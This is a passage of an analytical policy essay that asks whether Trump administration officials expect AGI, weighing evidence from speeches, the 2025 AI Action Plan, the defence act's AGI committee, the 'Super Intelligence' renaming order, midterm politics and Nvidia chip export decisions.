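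AI companies and their investors also tried to influence Congress through super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) tracked the spending, and *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarised the figures. The two main networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Of that, $21.3 million (42%) was spent for or against Alex Bores, a losing candidate who had written an AI regulation bill in New York's legislature.

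An OpenAI executive and investors in the company supplied much of Leading the Future's money. By 26 October the group had spent only $7.4 million on general election races and still had $34 million in cash. The unspent money may have mattered too, because politicians who remember what happened to Bores have a reason to avoid the subject of AI.

### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

In 2026 Hegseth cut ties with Anthropic after it refused to drop its safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous killing, according to Raw Story. They disagreed over whether a company may limit what the armed forces do with a model once they have bought it.

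The dispute between Hegseth and Anthropic provides almost no evidence about whether Hegseth expects AGI, because neither side's position depended on a view about it. A defence secretary would resent a supplier's veto whether he thought of the model as ordinary software or as a step towards superintelligence. Anthropic had reason to object in either case, since existing models can already sift surveillance data.

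It is better evidence about his priorities. In January he had ordered his department to be able to deploy the newest models within 30 days of release, and by breaking with a frontier company he lost access to some of those models. If speed had mattered most to him, he could have accepted the restrictions. Someone who thinks the race drives policy can reply that an army shouldn't depend on a supplier that may refuse its orders in a war. That argument is reasonable, but it is about control more than speed.

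Hostility to Anthropic spread beyond the Pentagon. In June 2026 Adam Thierer, an analyst at a libertarian think tank, said the administration's priorities seemed to have shifted "to first and foremost taking down Anthropic" (R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks*). In September, when the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down, Trump mocked him as a "perfect little angel". Sacks had already accused donors linked to effective altruism of manufacturing public distrust of AI. Officials who accept such charges may ignore a warning because of who gave it, without examining the forecast behind it.

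But the administration did not treat Anthropic consistently. Commerce reviewed its models, and Lutnick invited its co-founder Tom Brown to speak with him at the G20 meeting. One department was working with the company after another had broken with it, which is what we would expect if policy followed factions.

### Voters and the midterm elections

By September most Americans disagreed with Trump about AI. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, which Lange (2026), in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, reported, found that:

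- 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society.
- 55% thought that slowing AI development would be good, and 13% thought it would be bad.
- 73% said it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely, and 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world.

The margin of error was three percentage points. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents were concerned that AI could threaten human survival and that 86% supported independent safety standards. In October, another Reuters/Ipsos poll found that most voters thought neither the administration nor Congress took AI's risks seriously enough, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

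Trump called the danger of AI a hoax seven weeks before an election, which he would not have done if voters controlled AI policy. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Still, public worry may help explain why he held a signing ceremony for a voluntary accord and created a task force that would report after the vote, since both let him show concern while requiring little of companies.

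His officials were more cautious about data centres, which voters can see and hear. Curi reported that they had planned to avoid the subject at the G20 meeting, partly because it had become a contentious issue in the midterms. When Kratsios raised it anyway, he told reporters that data centres were ultimately a "community decision".

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger over data centres helped Democrats win control of Congress on 3 November. Exit polls suggest the help was limited. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue. Most people who opposed having one in their community voted for Democrats. But most Republicans opposed one too, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. CBS News also found that economic issues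 hurt Trump's party more. And a voter may object to a data centre because of its noise without having any opinion about superintelligence.

The super PACs did badly in the races where their money might have mattered. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that crypto and AI groups together spent $250 million on the elections, and that most of what they spent in competitive races backed losers. Most of the Republicans whom AI groups supported lost, including in South Carolina, the groups' largest general election bet. Public First, which favours regulation, called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against it (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The defeats don't show that voters punished candidates for taking AI money, since Republicans were losing for other reasons, but they do make the threat of such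 spending less frightening.

### Congress

Some members of Congress have talked about AGI more openly than the White House has. At a House hearing on competition with China in June 2025, the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi said he was working on an "AGI Safety Act". That September, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would have required developers to put advanced systems through an Energy Department testing programme before deploying them. The programme's stated concerns included superintelligence and loss of control.

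Proposals to regulate AI multiplied in 2026. Basu described a plan by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development and imprison violators for up to 20 years. Hawley was investigating AI's "existential risk". The Republican John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar wanted companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said Amodei's warning had convinced him "we must slow down development". House Speaker Mike Johnson said he would recall the House to vote on AI regulation "if we had the solution". He rejected an emergency moratorium and proposed a summit with the companies instead.

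None of these bills had become law by the start of December 2026. Their failure doesn't show how many members believe the forecasts, because Trump can veto a bill and overriding him takes two-thirds of both houses. The bills are also at most weak evidence of belief, since a member risks fairly little by sponsoring one that is unlikely to pass. Rogers risked more by departing from Trump's position while campaigning, though polls suggest that swing voters would have welcomed it.

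### Why interests depend on beliefs

Interests help explain who wins a dispute, but people's beliefs shape what they think their interests are. Suppose that light regulation would raise the value of an official's AI investments by $2 million, and that the official would consider a catastrophe as bad as losing $100 million. Light regulation is then in the official's interest only if it raises the chance of catastrophe by less than two percentage points. Whatever the figures, the official needs a belief about the risk to know which policy to favor. Sacks's financial ties gave him a reason to oppose regulation only because he thought the danger was small.

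Bessent's position also depends on what he believes about AI. A treasury secretary has to worry about financial stability, and Raw Story's *Trump frantically papers over disputes in his White House* (2026), relaying the New York Times, reports that officials were privately debating whether AI could destabilise the economy. Bessent's office gives him very little reason to want oversight unless he thinks AI could do this.

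Interests alone also can't explain the change of direction in 2026. Trump had many of the same donors when he revoked Biden's reporting rules in January 2025 and when his officials drafted a stricter oversight order in the spring of 2026. The difference was in the models, above all Anthropic's Mythos, and in what some officials thought such models could do.

Trump's beliefs still matter under the factional view, since advisers compete to persuade him because he signs the orders. He may have dropped the May order because Sacks reached him last, or because Sacks told him something he already believed. If he already believed it, Sacks's phone call mattered less than the reports suggest, and Trump's belief that the danger is a hoax limited what Bessent and Wiles could have persuaded him to do.

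### Telling factions from a race with China

The factional view can explain any decision after the fact by saying that the winners were stronger. To be useful it has to make predictions that differ from those of the view that officials accept the danger in order to beat China:

| Event | If the race drives policy | If factions drive policy |
|---|---|---|
| An influential adviser leaves | Little changes, since China is still competing | Policy moves towards the remaining camp |
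| China catches up | Officials protect the American lead more strictly | Each camp uses the news to support what it already wanted |
| Someone proposes safety research that wouldn't slow companies | Officials fund it | Officials fund it only if an influential group wants it |
| Companies want to sell advanced chips to China | Officials consistently refuse | The answer depends on who has prevailed most recently |

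The reaction to the Chinese model Kimi K3's success in July 2026 doesn't show whether policy followed beliefs about AI or factions and interests. Trump rejected the proposed regulator within two months, and he may have done so because he was worried about a shrinking US lead. But Sacks had opposed regulation long before Kimi K3 and cited it as another reason, and three executives were lobbying Trump at the same time.

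A dispute over chips in November is a better test of the two views. Bessent wanted to stop Chinese companies from using advanced Nvidia chips, while Lutnick resisted restrictions because he feared a trade war. Hours after the White House ordered a crackdown, Trump told reporters that he understood "both sides" and had yet to decide. "You can't say either is wrong or right," he said, according to Waldvogel and colleagues. A president who thought that the winner of the AI race would dominate the world could hardly be neutral about supplying China. Bessent, however, argued much as a believer in that race would, so the belief may well have motivated his camp even though it did not determine the president's policy.

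## What speeches and policy texts can show: the Paris speech, the Action Plan and "Super Intelligence"

On 11 February 2025, three weeks after taking office, JD Vance spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris. His remark about "hand-wringing" over safety is probably the best-known statement by a Trump official on the dangers of AI. Roll Call's 2,364-word transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), contains neither "AGI" nor "superintelligence".

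Vance gave the Paris speech on his first foreign trip in office (The Washington Times, 2025), and Fortune (2025) described it as his first major policy address as vice president. In it, he complained about two European Union laws, the Digital Services Act, which covers online content, and the GDPR, which covers personal data. He also said that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. The Los Angeles Times put this criticism in its headline, *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025). R Street, in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, welcomed the speech as a "full-throated rejection" of European-style regulation.

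Vance was trying to talk regulators out of regulating AI, so he had good reason not to tell them it might be catastrophic, whatever he believed. His omissions are therefore weak evidence of his views. Passages he didn't need for that argument are more informative.

### What each reading predicts for Paris

| Passage | Officials understood and kept quiet | Officials never examined the forecasts, or rejected them | Officials accept the danger to beat China | Factions and interests decide |
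|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI opportunity" instead of "AI safety" | Likely, to avoid the subject | Likely, because safety worries seem overblown | Likely, because caution costs time | Likely, because companies want fewer rules |
| "Hand-wringing about safety" | Possible, but a milder phrase would do | Likely | Possible, but he might call risk a price worth paying | Likely |
| A new industrial revolution | Likely | Likely, if he sees AI as a normal technology | Likely | Likely |
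| AI "will never replace human beings" | Possible, as reassurance | Likely | No clear prediction | Likely, to please workers |
| Large companies want safety rules for their own benefit | No clear prediction | Likely, because it explains the warnings away | Unlikely, because those companies are leading the race | Likely, to please smaller companies |
| Warnings about authoritarian states | Likely | Likely, as commercial rivals and spies | Likely, with stress on who builds the most powerful AI | Likely, because they sell rival products |
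| Some safety concerns remain | Likely | Possible, as a courtesy | Likely, with a reason why speed matters more | Possible, as a courtesy |

Vance opened by saying that his subject was AI opportunity, not AI safety, which he recalled as the title of an earlier conference. Britain had hosted the first of these meetings, the AI Safety Summit, in November 2023. France had already dropped "safety" from the title when it invited him to an "Action Summit", so he was partly following his hosts. We would expect this passage under all four readings, so it doesn't help us choose between them.

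Vance's famous line, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," comes almost halfway through the Paris speech, in a passage about electricity. He had just said that some of America's friends were closing down their industries and driving reliable power off their grids, and he went on to say that building power plants and chip factories would win the AI future. His main point was that Europe was building too little. The line is still slight evidence that he wasn't privately alarmed, because an alarmed person could have argued for power plants without mocking people who shared his alarm. The word "won" fits the idea of AI as a race, but he didn't say who else might win or what the winner would gain.

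### The industrial revolution without the job losses

A minute later Vance spoke of "a new industrial revolution, one on par with the invention of the steam engine", which is very close to the definition of transformative AI. Within a month of taking office, the vice president was telling the world that AI could be transformative if regulators did not get in the way. But people who expect AGI within a few years and people who think of AI as a normal technology can both compare it to the steam engine.

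The details of his comparison fit the normal-technology view better. He said he was most excited that AI was grounded in "the real and the physical economy", and he stressed how much it would depend on people who work with their hands. He expected it mainly to transform "the world of atoms". By contrast, people who forecast a rapid takeoff expect AI to take over software engineering and AI research first, which are done on computers, and to reach factories later.

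Vance's claim about jobs is the best evidence in the speech that he did not expect AGI. He said AI would make people more productive and "will never replace human beings". Employers could use AGI to replace a great many workers if it were cheap enough, and Vance didn't limit his claim to the next few years. He added that too many AI industry leaders "miss the point" when they talk about the fear of replacing workers, which shows that he had heard at least some of their predictions.

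Politicians who fear mass unemployment also have reason to sound reassuring, and some of Vance's wording suggests a political commitment more than a forecast. Near the end of the speech, he said that the administration would "refuse to view AI as a purely disruptive technology" that would inevitably automate jobs away. He then claimed, more modestly, that almost all of AI's "most immediate applications" would supplement people's work. If a vice president who rejected the AGI forecasts would say something like this with probability 0.8, and one who believed them would do so with probability 0.5, then someone who started out undecided should become about 62% confident that Vance rejected them. These probabilities are invented, but a much larger gap between them would be hard to justify.

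### Incumbents, authoritarian states and Lafayette's sword

Vance said that the people who demanded regulation most aggressively were very often those who already had a market advantage. When a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, he said, governments should ask whether those rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. He promised to keep "big tech, little tech" and everyone else on a level playing field.

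This passage fits badly with the view that officials accept the danger in order to beat China. If America had to reach superintelligence first, almost regardless of the risk, a few giant companies with most of the chips would be a national asset, and fairness to start-ups would matter much less. The passage fits the factional view well, since Vance is a former venture capitalist and investors in start-ups dislike rules that only large companies can afford to follow. It also fits the view that he never examined the forecasts, because its argument gave him a reason to discount AI companies' warnings without considering whether they were true. But someone who believed the forecasts could also suspect the companies of exploiting them.

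Vance then warned about authoritarian states. He never named China, but his examples, such as cheap security cameras and 5G equipment, clearly pointed to it. He accused some regimes of stealing AI and using it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda, and promised to "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities that threaten all of our people". That promise is the nearest he came to describing a race whose winner would gain a decisive advantage. The rest of the passage is closer to a sales pitch. He had already said that America wanted to be the world's "partner of choice" for AI, and he now warned countries that buying from its rival would chain them to "an authoritarian master".

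Vance ended with a story about holding the sword of the Marquis de Lafayette, the French general who fought in the American Revolution. He said that weapons like it were dangerous in the wrong hands but "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity in the right hands". He said that if the assembled countries held back on other things that might seem dangerous, "things like AI", they would alter the future of the project that Lafayette and the American founders began. He added that this didn't mean "all concerns about safety go out the window", but that "focus matters".

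This passage is more informative than the hand-wringing line, because Vance could easily have rebuked the Europeans without mentioning danger. He granted that AI might be dangerous and argued that holding back would be worse, which is the general form of the argument for racing. But he compared AI to a sword, which does nothing unless somebody picks it up. The danger he had in mind was misuse by bad people, and nothing in the comparison suggests a system that escapes its owners' control. He also didn't give China as the reason for not holding back, though he did that May when a columnist asked him about a pause.

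Vance's decision to go to Paris and argue against regulation accounts for most of what he said there, so the passages in his speech shouldn't be counted as independent evidence. Suppose that someone who took AGI seriously would be 80% as likely as someone who didn't to say each of five dismissive things. If the five were independent, the combined likelihood ratio would be 0.8^5, or about 0.33, and an observer who began 50% confident that Vance took AGI seriously should fall to 25%. If we count the speech as a single piece of evidence with a ratio of 0.8, the observer falls only to 44%.

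The speech also can't show what Vance thought later. In May he said he had read the scenario *AI 2027*, which came out in April, after the speech.

### What the Action Plan contains

Vance mentioned in Paris that the administration was developing an AI action plan. The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), signed by Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, on 23 July. A search of its text finds no "AGI", "artificial general intelligence", "superintelligence" or "AI safety".

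The Action Plan predicted that AI would bring "an industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance—all at once". It opened with a statement by Trump that breakthroughs in AI and similar fields could "reshape the global balance of power". It also promised, as Vance had, that AI would complement Americans' work and not replace it.

Several of the recommendations would be useful to a government that was preparing for AGI:

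- CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, should work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. The authors wrote that the most powerful systems might pose new risks "in the near future", including cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons.
- CAISI should also examine foreign models for "backdoors and other malicious behavior".
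- DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, should lead a programme on interpretability (working out why a model behaves as it does), on ways to control AI systems and on making them robust against attack.
- Institutions that receive federal research money should have to order synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen both the orders and the customers. The authors wanted the government to enforce this, because they did not want to depend on voluntary promises.
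- Intelligence agencies should collect information about foreign frontier AI projects that might affect national security.
- The government should write standards for data centres that can withstand "the most determined and capable nation-state actors".
- The Pentagon should make agreements with cloud companies that give it priority access to computing power in a national emergency.
- A new research centre at the Labor Department should plan for "a range of potential AI impact levels" on jobs.

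Each of these measures also makes sense without AGI. The Action Plan justifies interpretability research on the grounds that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence "or other applications where lives are at stake", which would be true even if AI never improved again. Screening DNA orders would make sense even without AI, since people have been able to order DNA for years. Dean Ball, the plan's main drafter, later said the emergency computing passage was about a military takeover of data centres, but the text refers only to agreements for priority access. The Pentagon has had similar agreements with airlines since the 1950s.

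A few passages suggest that the plan was not written in expectation of imminent AGI. The Action Plan says that the obstacle was not necessarily the models but "limited and slow adoption", especially in large organisations. *America's AI Action Plan*, the government's web page about the plan, goes further and credits the uses of technology with creating growth and jobs. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would agree with this emphasis on adoption and use. Someone who expected AGI within three years would be more likely to plan around the capabilities models were about to gain.

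The Action Plan also mentions malicious behaviour by AI only when it discusses foreign systems. Biden's 2023 order applied the idea of models evading human control to American companies as well. The nearest equivalents in Trump's plan are the research on control and a promise in the introduction to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks".

### The dispute over the plan's silence

Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who had noticed the missing terms when the plan came out, was nevertheless pleased with it. He disliked its language about a race and objected that the introduction promised a golden age without mentioning any possible downside. But he thought the proposals were "far superior to the rhetoric", and was especially glad of the sections on interpretability, frontier-model evaluations and biosecurity. His main complaint was that many of the provisions were too weak to achieve their aims.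 He added that the plan might seem insufficient to people who thought AGI was likely in 2028.

Other people who worry about AI also liked parts of the plan. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI listed the section on frontier-model evaluations first among the plan's promising features, but cautioned in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (2025) that its value would depend on what agencies did with it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, praised the plan's call for investment in interpretability and control.

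James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, who is sceptical of regulation, was less satisfied with the plan. In *Trump's New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient* (2025), he praised its emphasis on building and agreed with the White House that nobody should try to manage an industrial revolution with "compliance checklists". But he found the plan "conspicuously silent" on AGI and superintelligence. He feared that this left the country vulnerable to machines that might outthink their creators and act against their wishes, and he thought the chance of that was probably not zero. He pointed to researchers who had proposed new doctrines of deterrence, closer oversight of data centres and monitoring of frontier models. Insurance Journal's *'AI Action Plan' Does Not Address AGI, Superintelligence, or Alternate Intelligence* (2025) makes a narrower complaint, that the plan acknowledges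 nobody fully understands current models but does not discuss how much worse that problem might become with AGI.

Congressional Democrats objected to the lack of regulation and named AGI as an example of the more powerful models that companies were developing. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst whom Zvi quoted, observed that their response mentioned AGI once and that the plan never mentioned it.

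Zvi and Pethokoukis agree about what the plan contains and omits, but they differ over how much the omission matters. That depends on whether preparing for superintelligence requires different policies from preparing for ordinary AI. Zvi argued that at current levels of effort it mostly doesn't. He thought spending much more on alignment and evaluations was common sense even for people whose only fear was losing the race, because governments and companies can't use systems they can't rely on. He also argued that the right precautions would be much the same whether the chance of a good outcome was 90% or 10%.

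If Zvi is right, the plan's silence did little harm, but we also can't infer much about its signatories from it, because believers and sceptics would have recommended the same things. If Pethokoukis is right that superintelligence needs policies of its own, their absence is evidence that the signatories weren't planning for it, or couldn't agree to say that they were. Pethokoukis wrote that he hoped some people in the White House were thinking about such issues. Ball, who drafted the plan, later said that he was, but that ideas about governing dangerous AI were hard to raise there. Both writers may therefore have been partly right, since Ball had AGI in mind but the plan left out the measures that only AGI would justify.

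Anthropic said it was encouraged by the Action Plan, and so did people who think worry about AI is foolish. Zvi suggested that the worried had looked at the proposed actions, while many of the unworried cared more about the tone. If he is right, the administration's wording was aimed at the unworried while its recommendations satisfied the worried, so the wording is a poor guide to what the government would do.

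### AGI in the defence act

Congress used the term that the White House had avoided. On 18 December 2025 Trump signed the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, the annual defence policy law. Section 1535 required the secretary of defense to establish, by 1 April 2026, an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee co-chaired by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

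The committee's first duty is to develop a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems more advanced than today's, including any that approach or reach AGI. It must also forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, study rival countries' efforts to reach it, and work out how the department should oversee such systems. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027, and the committee expires at the end of that year.

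This is the plainest reference to AGI in the texts discussed here, and it has the force of law. It is good evidence that some members of Congress, or their staff, thought AGI was plausible enough to plan for. The schedule suggests only moderate urgency. The drafters would be unlikely to have asked for a report so soon if they thought AGI was decades away, but if they had expected it in 2027, they would probably have wanted the report before that year began.

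Trump's signature on the act shows almost nothing about his own beliefs about AGI. The act authorised about $900 billion of defence spending, and no president would veto it because of a committee on AGI. Three weeks after Trump signed it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that did not mention AGI, although the act had just ordered him to set up that committee. Only the act took AGI seriously, probably because different people wrote the two documents.

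### The "Super Intelligence" order

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the order *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). It requires federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in all official communications, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* (2026). Hours earlier, he and nearly two dozen technology leaders had discussed AI's risks at a lunch that also produced their voluntary accord.

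Stanciuc explained that the new name applies to letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Where the order applies, the government no longer recognises the old term. Existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt, and everything else changes only as far as the law allows. The order also gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a definition for Congress and to advise whether it should replace the one in the statute. In *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, the law firm Wiley therefore saw the order as a sign of possible changes to federal law.

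Until Congress makes such a change, "Super Intelligence" (SI) is only a new name for AI. If a federal agency used AI to sort its post on 28 September, the same software counted as "Super Intelligence" two days later. Any official claim about what SI can do is therefore equivalent to the same claim about AI.

Trump told the United Nations that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake, a reason for the name change that had nothing to do with forecasts. According to Stanciuc, the White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), gives a similar reason, that the old name implies the tools merely copy human thinking. Politico, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), called the order an effort to "rebrand the technology amid calls to rein in its development".

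The way Trump chose the name also suggests that he had little interest in its technical meaning. Before signing the order, he asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". The first won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. "Superior intelligence" has no particular meaning among researchers, and Trump probably would not have offered it as an option if he had wanted to announce that superintelligence was coming.

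The president may also have believed that AI was about to become far more capable than people, but all four readings are consistent with his wanting an impressive name for an industry he supports. The renaming fits least well with the idea that he privately feared superintelligence, since he took a word that researchers associate with a possible catastrophe and used it to praise existing products. It also makes real warnings harder to write, because an official who warns a colleague about superintelligence now has to explain that the word doesn't refer to products such as the department's chatbot.

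### How much vocabulary can prove

Word searches can understate or overstate the government's awareness of what AI could do. The term AGI does not appear in the Action Plan, although the man who drafted most of it expected AGI. "Super Intelligence" will appear in federal documents from October 2026 onwards in descriptions of ordinary software. Counts of these terms are therefore poor evidence that the government had no awareness in July 2025 or a great deal fifteen months later.

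The words used in speeches and policy texts are much better evidence that people have heard of an idea than of what they expect to happen and when. Vance must have known that AI leaders talked about replacing workers, because he criticised them for it, and lawmakers must have chosen deliberately to mention AGI in a defence act. But none of the texts gives a date for AGI, so we can't tell from them whether anyone thought it would arrive before Trump leaves office in January 2029.

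Statements that work against the speaker's own purpose deserve more weight. American courts admit some second-hand statements on a similar principle, because people rarely say damaging things about themselves unless they are true. The Action Plan promotes rapid adoption of AI by businesses and agencies, yet it says that even experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. Vance wanted less regulation, yet he acknowledged that AI might be dangerous in the wrong hands. Both admissions were probably sincere. Neither Vance nor the Action Plan made a comparable admission about AGI or about losing control of it. This silence is weak evidence that Vance and the plan's signatories did not expect AGI, since they had good reasons to avoid the subject whether or not they expected it.

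## What costly decisions reveal: chip exports, testing bodies, state laws and spending

A decision depends on what people want as well as what they believe. An official who approves a sale of AI chips to China may doubt that AGI is near. But the official may instead expect AGI soon and think China will get the chips anyway, or may want to please the company that sells them.

A decision is therefore the best evidence of a belief when people with the same goal would choose differently depending on whether they held it. Chip exports are a good test because Trump's officials nearly all say that they want America to stay ahead of China. Approving a sale does a president little political harm, so it isn't a costly signal in the usual sense. But a president who thought the chips could decide the balance of power would expect the sale to do enormous damage, so approval can be strong evidence that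 he didn't think so.

### How the chip controls tightened and loosened

In October 2022 Biden's Commerce Department stopped Nvidia and its competitors from selling their best AI chips to China without a licence. Jake Sullivan had said a few weeks earlier that America should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT, and the department justified the controls mainly by citing weapons, military planning and surveillance.

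The 2022 rule covered chips that calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded by designing versions for China with slower connections but nearly the same calculating power. In October 2023 the department dropped the test for connection speed and relied on "total processing performance" (TPP). TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Any data centre chip that scored 4,800 or more needed a licence. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored about 2,400 and was slow at training models but good at running finished ones.

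Biden's last major chip policy was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. It would have created a worldwide licensing system with different terms for different groups of countries, and it also controlled exports of some model weights, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Even friendly countries such as Poland and Switzerland faced limits on how many chips they could buy. The rule came closer than any other American policy of the period to treating AI the way governments treat nuclear material, and it angered the industry and allies. But Biden published it in his last week in office and gave companies until May to comply, which left Trump to defend it. The rule is therefore weaker evidence of what Biden's officials believed than its severity suggests.

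Trump's Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It had already halted sales of the H20 to China in April, but in July it told Nvidia they could resume, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. On 8 December 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, Trump said he would allow sales of the far more powerful H200. In January 2026 the department began considering applications one by one.

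The H200 scores about 15,800, more than six times as much as the H20 and more than three times the 2023 rule's licensing threshold. The government also takes a share of the proceeds through a 25% tariff, which it collects when the chips pass through the United States on their way from a factory in Taiwan to China. The chips probably take this route because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

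### How many chips the government approved

By 11 May 2026 the department had approved sales of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to a House committee report described in *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (Associated Press via PBS News, 2026). The approvals included 75,000 chips for Alibaba and 150,000 for Tencent, both of which the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military.

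An H200 can do about 10^15 operations a second. If Alibaba put its 75,000 chips in one cluster and ran them at 40% of their theoretical speed, a training run of 10^26 operations, the size that Biden's 2023 order required American companies to report, would take:

10^26 ÷ (75,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 3.3 million seconds, or about 39 days

The Commerce Department did show some caution, approving only about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million chips that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell under the same applications. It also says that applicants must meet significant extra security requirements. But The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, had pressed his staff to speed up the approvals.

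Few of these chips reached China at first. Kessler told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that when China admitted its first deliveries in August, it required companies to keep most of their approved H200 purchases outside the mainland. In early November about 600,000 were in Hong Kong. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In mid-November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it was no longer shipping them but gave no reason, according to the Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

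### The November 2026 rule and the bills in Congress

Chinese companies can also rent remote access to American chips in other countries' data centres. The administration restricted this on 16 November 2026. A few days earlier, Huang had resigned amid scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China (Tang 2026, *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology*). Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 760 H200s, or roughly 1% of the number the administration had approved for Alibaba to buy.

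The press release announcing the rule is strong evidence for the factional view. In it, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau stated that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)). Lutnick had opposed Bessent over tighter limits, so his department was publishing his opponent's policy and publicly saying so. The bureau also called the hardware "super intelligence (SI) chips", following Trump's renaming order.

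The rule also formally repealed most of Biden's Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. This changed little in practice because Trump's officials had never enforced it. Still, they had eighteen months to design a replacement for the weight control, and someone who feared that China might steal or buy a decisive AI system would have wanted one.

Four days later Bessent told CNBC that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that the older Nvidia chips needed no further limits. So even Bessent, who led the stricter camp, accepted H200 sales in principle, though he gave up very little because Nvidia had just stopped those sales.

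Members of Congress want to go further. In July, lawmakers moved to add three export-control measures to the annual defence bill (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). In September, Senate Democrats pressed Trump on export controls as he met Xi (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The main measure would ban sales of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months but leave the H200 to case-by-case licensing (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Also on 3 December, Lutnick agreed to testify about how Nvidia's technology had reached China (The National, *US Commerce Secretary Howard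 Lutnick agrees to testify before Congress on Nvidia*, 2026).

Each of the main decisions has an explanation that doesn't involve AGI:

| Decision | What it might suggest | An ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Controls of October 2022 and 2023 | Biden's officials expected AI to decide the balance of power | They wanted to slow China's military |
| Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | They expected AGI within years | They wanted to stop smuggling through other countries |
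| H20 halt, April 2025 | Trump's officials feared Chinese AI | They were in a tariff war with China |
| H20 resumption, July 2025 | They doubted that AI would be decisive | They wanted China to supply rare earth minerals |
| H200 approval, December 2025 | They doubted it even more | Huang had persuaded Trump |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | They had come to fear Chinese AI | Nvidia was at the centre of a scandal |

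### Would anyone who expected decisive AI sell these chips?

Critics of the sales argue that advanced AI will determine which country is more powerful, and that China has plenty of engineers and electricity but too few good chips. If they are right, selling China the chips would be one of the worst things an American government could do. At Davos in January 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so Amodei had a commercial reason to object, but people who want to preserve America's lead for security reasons were just as angry. They wanted to deny Chinese laboratories computing power, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

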